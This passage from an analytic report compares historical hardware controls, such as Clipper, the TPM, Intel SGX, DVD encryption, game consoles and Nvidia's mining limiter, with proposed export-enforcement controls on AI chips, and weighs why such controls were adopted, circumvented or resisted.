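| Game consoles | Under 1 year to over 12 years | Online updates, except for fixed circuitry | Standard on every major console |
| Intel SGX | 3 years | Microcode updates and new attestation keys | Gone from new PCs; retirement from servers announced |
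| Nvidia mining limiter | Under 3 weeks | New firmware, on new cards only | Removed in October 2022 |

### Adoption: owners' gains and gatekeepers

Few buyers chose any of this hardware for the control inside it, except the cloud customers who wanted SGX. The controls that spread furthest came with something else people wanted, such as films, games or a new version of Windows, which a single company or licensor could withhold. A control's benefit to the hardware's owner better explains why people tolerated it than why they acquired it.

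The TPM is a good test of a mandate's effect because the same component existed before and after one. Its main use, disk encryption, had been available for years before Microsoft's 2016 rule put a working TPM in nearly every new PC, so a new benefit to owners can't account for the change. Firmware TPMs had also lowered the price, and manufacturers might have resisted the rule if each PC had still needed a separate chip. But the low price alone would not have been enough, because manufacturers can ship even a free component switched off.

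Intel removed SGX from PCs even though the disc licence required it. It kept developing SGX for servers, where no licence required it but cloud providers could sell services that used it. A gatekeeper has power only over companies that need its approval, and Intel could do without the disc licensor's approval, while PC makers needed Microsoft's.

Copy controls spread much further under licence than under statute. The Audio Home Recording Act applied to machines that met a definition, which excluded computers. The DVD licence applied to any machine that needed the keys, including computer drives. Picker (2002) explains in *From Edison to the Broadcast Flag* that encryption made such a difference because it let copyright owners set limits in advance, as the owner of a physical object can. Previously, they had been able to sue to stop a use or to collect damages afterwards. The broadcast flag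 lacked this advantage, since on an unencrypted signal it could serve "at most as an advisory notification", according to *The Broadcast Flag*.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of licences. DVD players were popular in their own right, while digital audio recorders were expensive and reached the market late, and no licence would have made them sell. The licensors also relied on the DMCA's ban on circumvention. Macrovision's protection needed both kinds of mandate, since the DVD licence required players to add it to their output and a statute required recorders to respond to it.

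Government purchasing failed to create a market for Clipper, but it worked for the TPM, which already had one.

### Circumvention: lower value rather than an end

None of these controls clearly ended because someone defeated it. Clipper sold badly before its flaw became public, SGX had few users on PCs, and the mining limiter lasted a few months after it had lost most of its usefulness. DVD encryption, HDCP and Blu-ray protection were all defeated early but are still in use.

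A failure made a control less effective, and how much less depended on how easily the failure spread. One decrypted film can be shared with everyone, so the DVD system soon did little to stop owners from copying. It still bound manufacturers, because they had signed contracts and had assets a court could reach. One of them, Kaleidescape, lost in court a decade after the encryption failed.

By contrast, unlocking a console or an AI chip usually frees only that one device. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers it economically implausible even for a state to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. Ansari worries more about sabotage during design or manufacture, because a single hidden weakness would reach every chip in a production run.

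How long a control lasted also depended on how much its maker invested in it. The Xbox One's protection lasted about six times as long as that of its contemporary, the PlayStation 4. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be* (TEE stands for trusted execution environment), a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, argues that enclave makers have had less reason to invest so much. It attributes many enclave failures to weak demand for high security rather than to limits of the technology. Flashbots has an interest in this argument because it wants better enclaves for its own work, but one of the post's examples is persuasive. Intel dropped SGX's original protection against someone replacing the contents of memory with an older copy because it slowed the processor.

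That change came with the larger server version, which complicates the contrast between PCs and servers because the version that did better commercially was weaker in one respect against someone with physical access. Server customers could accept this because cloud providers guard their buildings. SGX's longer life on servers is therefore evidence of demand, but little evidence of whether it could restrain a hostile owner.

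### Trust: who held the keys, and who could check

Millions of Windows users have accepted an arrangement that resembles the one Clipper's critics rejected. Microsoft holds copies of their disk recovery keys and gives them to the FBI when it receives a valid legal order. Here a company holds the keys instead of the government, the copies are also useful to the users, and most users never had to decide whether to share them. So escrow alone doesn't make people refuse a product, although the comparison can't show how much it matters who holds the keys.

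Households seem to have cared mainly about what a key could unlock. Console makers hold all the important keys and let few outsiders inspect them. Players hardly object, because the keys protect games rather than private conversations.

Governments and technical buyers paid much more attention to who could check and control the hardware. Germany wanted owners to have full control of trusted-computing functions, China wrote its own standard, and Linux developers accepted SGX only once a machine's operator could decide which enclaves ran. Nvidia has denied that the H20 has a back door, but outsiders can't easily verify that. CSIS warns that the more people associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors have to offer "trusted alternatives".

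Inspection can also miss flaws. Independent laboratories certified Infineon's security chips, yet the chips' faulty keys went unnoticed for about five years. Secrecy also failed for DVDs, whose designers had kept a weak cipher from most experts.

Petrie and colleagues propose an open-source design, the reverse of what copy-protection licences have usually required. Seltzer (2010), in *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good*, argues that these licences' "robustness requirements", the rules against tampering by users, are incompatible with open-source software. The conflict is less severe in hardware, because a maker can publish a design while the chip still rejects unsigned changes. The Xbox One provides modest evidence for this, since a Microsoft engineer publicly explained much of its security in 2019 and no major failure followed for more than six years. But no case in the table combined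 a fully open design with a control that owners wanted to defeat, so the historical record can't show whether openness would persuade a suspicious buyer.

### Resistance: when makers fought and when they complied

Manufacturers usually complied when a control solved a problem for them or when their competitors had to include it too. Makers of audio recorders escaped lawsuits, makers of disc players got films, and PC makers all faced the same rule from Microsoft. Manufacturers fought when a control threatened foreign sales, as escrowed encryption did, or gave a regulator power over their designs, as the Hollings bill would have. The cost of the component was seldom their main complaint.

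Nvidia has taken both positions. It limited mining voluntarily because it expected to gain. In 2025 it lobbied Congress to remove an earlier chip-export measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that the measure's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Jensen Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it.

Nvidia's treatment of its own monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, changed over the same period. In December 2025 Nvidia presented the software as "opt-in" and emphasised that it would help operators keep their GPUs running. Less than a year later, with Congress about to impose its own requirement, the company made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia may also be using commercial privileges to get monitoring adopted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*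 relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

Buyers mostly resisted by doing nothing. They left the TPM switched off, kept Windows 10 or didn't buy a digital audio tape recorder. Public protest was a poor guide to their behavior. Critics in a dozen languages attacked trusted computing, but the TPM is now in nearly every new PC. Digital audio tape attracted much less public anger and still failed with consumers.

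### Whether mandated hardware always fails

Clipper's failure has become a general argument against hardware controls. Nvidia's post about it has a heading that reads "Hard-Coded, Single-Point Controls Are Always a Bad Idea". CNAS (2024) compares Clipper with a more successful example, security features that determine which operating systems can run on a device and so help deter theft.

The TPM and game consoles are enough to disprove "always", but they support different conclusions. The TPM shows that a dominant company can put security hardware into hundreds of millions of machines. But for most of its history it protected owners from other people, so its wide adoption is weak evidence that a control can restrain the owner. Its use against cheating in games, which restrains the owner, is closer to an export control but is only a few years old.

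Consoles provide much better evidence that hardware can restrain its owners. Their makers have kept most customers from running unapproved software for decades, and the Xbox One's protection withstood its owners for over 12 years. But the maker designed the whole machine and ran the online service, and owners who defeated the protection would gain a few hundred dollars' worth of games. The record is still consistent with a narrower version of the popular lesson. None of the controls in the table held for long against well-funded owners who had a lot to gain and did not need the maker's services. The miners came closest to that description, and the repaired limiter remained fully effective against them for about three months.

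Whether a case counts as a failure depends on what the control was supposed to achieve, so a designer, a licensor and a regulator could agree on the facts and still judge the same control differently. The DVD system failed as encryption in less than three years, but it kept manufacturers under contract, and disc sales continued to grow. Digital audio recorders generally had the copy limit the law required, but the law hardly affected copying because few people bought the recorders. The mining limiter achieved its technical purpose of making a card less profitable for miners, but nobody has shown how many more gamers got one.

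The record might also look better if the cases included more controls that work without trouble. Such controls attract less attention, and these eight cases are well documented because people argued about them or broke them. CNAS notes that some companies already sell hardware with operating licences, and Ansari cites Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. Smart cards and payment terminals have also had to resist physical attack for decades.

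Other gaps in the evidence, such as failures that stayed secret, make the controls look more effective than they were. Proposals that failed in Congress produced no hardware to evaluate, although the opposition that stopped them is also a drawback of mandates.

Eight cases could not establish a universal rule in any event. If each new control independently had a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all eight would fail is

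(1 − p)⁸

If each control had a 31% chance of succeeding, the chance of all eight failing would be about 5%, so even eight failures out of eight would be compatible with nearly one control in three succeeding. The cases also aren't independent. Intel helped create the TPM, HDCP and Blu-ray protection as well as SGX, and Nvidia made both the mining limiter and the processor in the original Switch. Later designers could also learn from earlier mistakes, though a company involved in several cases could repeat its own.

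### Where AI chips are easier to control

Very few companies can make the most advanced processors, and Gomes quotes the argument that computing power comes from "an extremely concentrated supply chain". This favours controls, because a rule for a handful of companies could reach nearly all new chips, as Microsoft's rule for PC makers did. But the advantage may be temporary, and chipmaking would have to stay concentrated until the controls were widely deployed. Ansari cites an estimate that a meter inside the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

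AI chips are expensive enough that their makers can afford protection that would have been too expensive for a DVD player. A control that adds 1% to the price of a $40,000 GPU costs $400, about 15 times the price of the Clipper chip. But high prices also reward smuggling. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites a $2.8 million markup as the reason buyers take the risk. High prices therefore favour controls only where unlocking a chip costs more than the buyer would gain.

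AI chips are concentrated in data centres, where an inspector can visit and count them, whereas no film studio could inspect every living room. This favours controls on AI chips and makes them easier to design. Ansari argues that a chip doesn't have to be tamper-proof against a state if tampering leaves marks that an inspector can find later. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle.

Inspectors still have to find the site, because a smuggler won't declare it. Power consumption and heat can reveal an undisclosed data centre, but Ansari cautions that power readings alone don't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. Training is also becoming less tied to one place. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Those models are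 small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can work for the largest ones.

Operators of AI chips want continuing support from the manufacturer, including firmware, replacement parts and, above all, the next generation of chips. This helps a manufacturer enforce controls, much as online services help console makers enforce theirs. Demand for Nvidia's GPUs still exceeds supply, so the company decides which neoclouds can grow. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reports that Nvidia now asks neoclouds who their customers are and what those customers need before it allocates chips, and can take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Someone with smuggled GPUs has no such relationship to lose, although the lack of official support probably makes a large system harder to run.

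### Where AI chips are harder to control

**State adversaries with physical possession.** Unlike film pirates and miners, a government that obtains AI chips can take them apart in national laboratories. This counts strongly against any control that must work without inspections. RAND's researchers, quoted by Ansari, say the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Ansari also suspects that Petrie's proposed security blocks, at 40,000 transistors each, are too small for the kind of defences smart cards use.

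The number of chips matters as much as the attacker's skill. Petrie gives the example of a secret project with $1 billion to unlock 10,000 chips. That allows $100,000 per chip, more than twice the price of many GPUs. A method that costs that much per chip would be a serious burden even for a state, while a reusable software method would cost almost nothing after the first success.

Data centres already contain many GPUs without the new controls. These will make the controls less effective for several years, just as millions of older receivers would not have enforced the broadcast flag. Software can help a little. For example, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence lets operators monitor an H100, though without attestation. The problem should shrink faster than it did with PCs, because old chips become uncompetitive for training leading models.

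**Rival Chinese suppliers.** Buyers could choose foreign products over escrowed encryption, whereas DVD buyers had no other disc with the same films. AI chips fall in between, since Chinese companies make alternatives but Nvidia's chips are still in heavy demand. Competition weakens the case for controls, most of all in countries that can legally buy from both American and Chinese suppliers. A customer in Malaysia or Brazil might choose a Chinese supplier to avoid American supervision, and those sales could help the supplier improve. Competition matters less in China, because export rules already forbid sales of the most advanced American chips there.

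AI developers can rent GPUs thousands of kilometres away, whereas console players normally have the console with them. This makes location checks less useful and rules for rental companies more useful, since those companies have names, addresses and customer records. Under the November 2026 rule, an overseas data centre needs a US licence if it supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s on BIS's usual measure. According to Faisal, data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027. Udinmwen writes that Nvidia has reportedly gone further and told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

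Renting also takes away one of the smuggler's main advantages, because a customer who reaches a chip only through the internet can't open it in a laboratory. An honest rental company can therefore protect the hardware much as cloud providers protect SGX servers. But if the company is working with the restricted customer, someone with a reason to defeat the control again has physical access to the chip.
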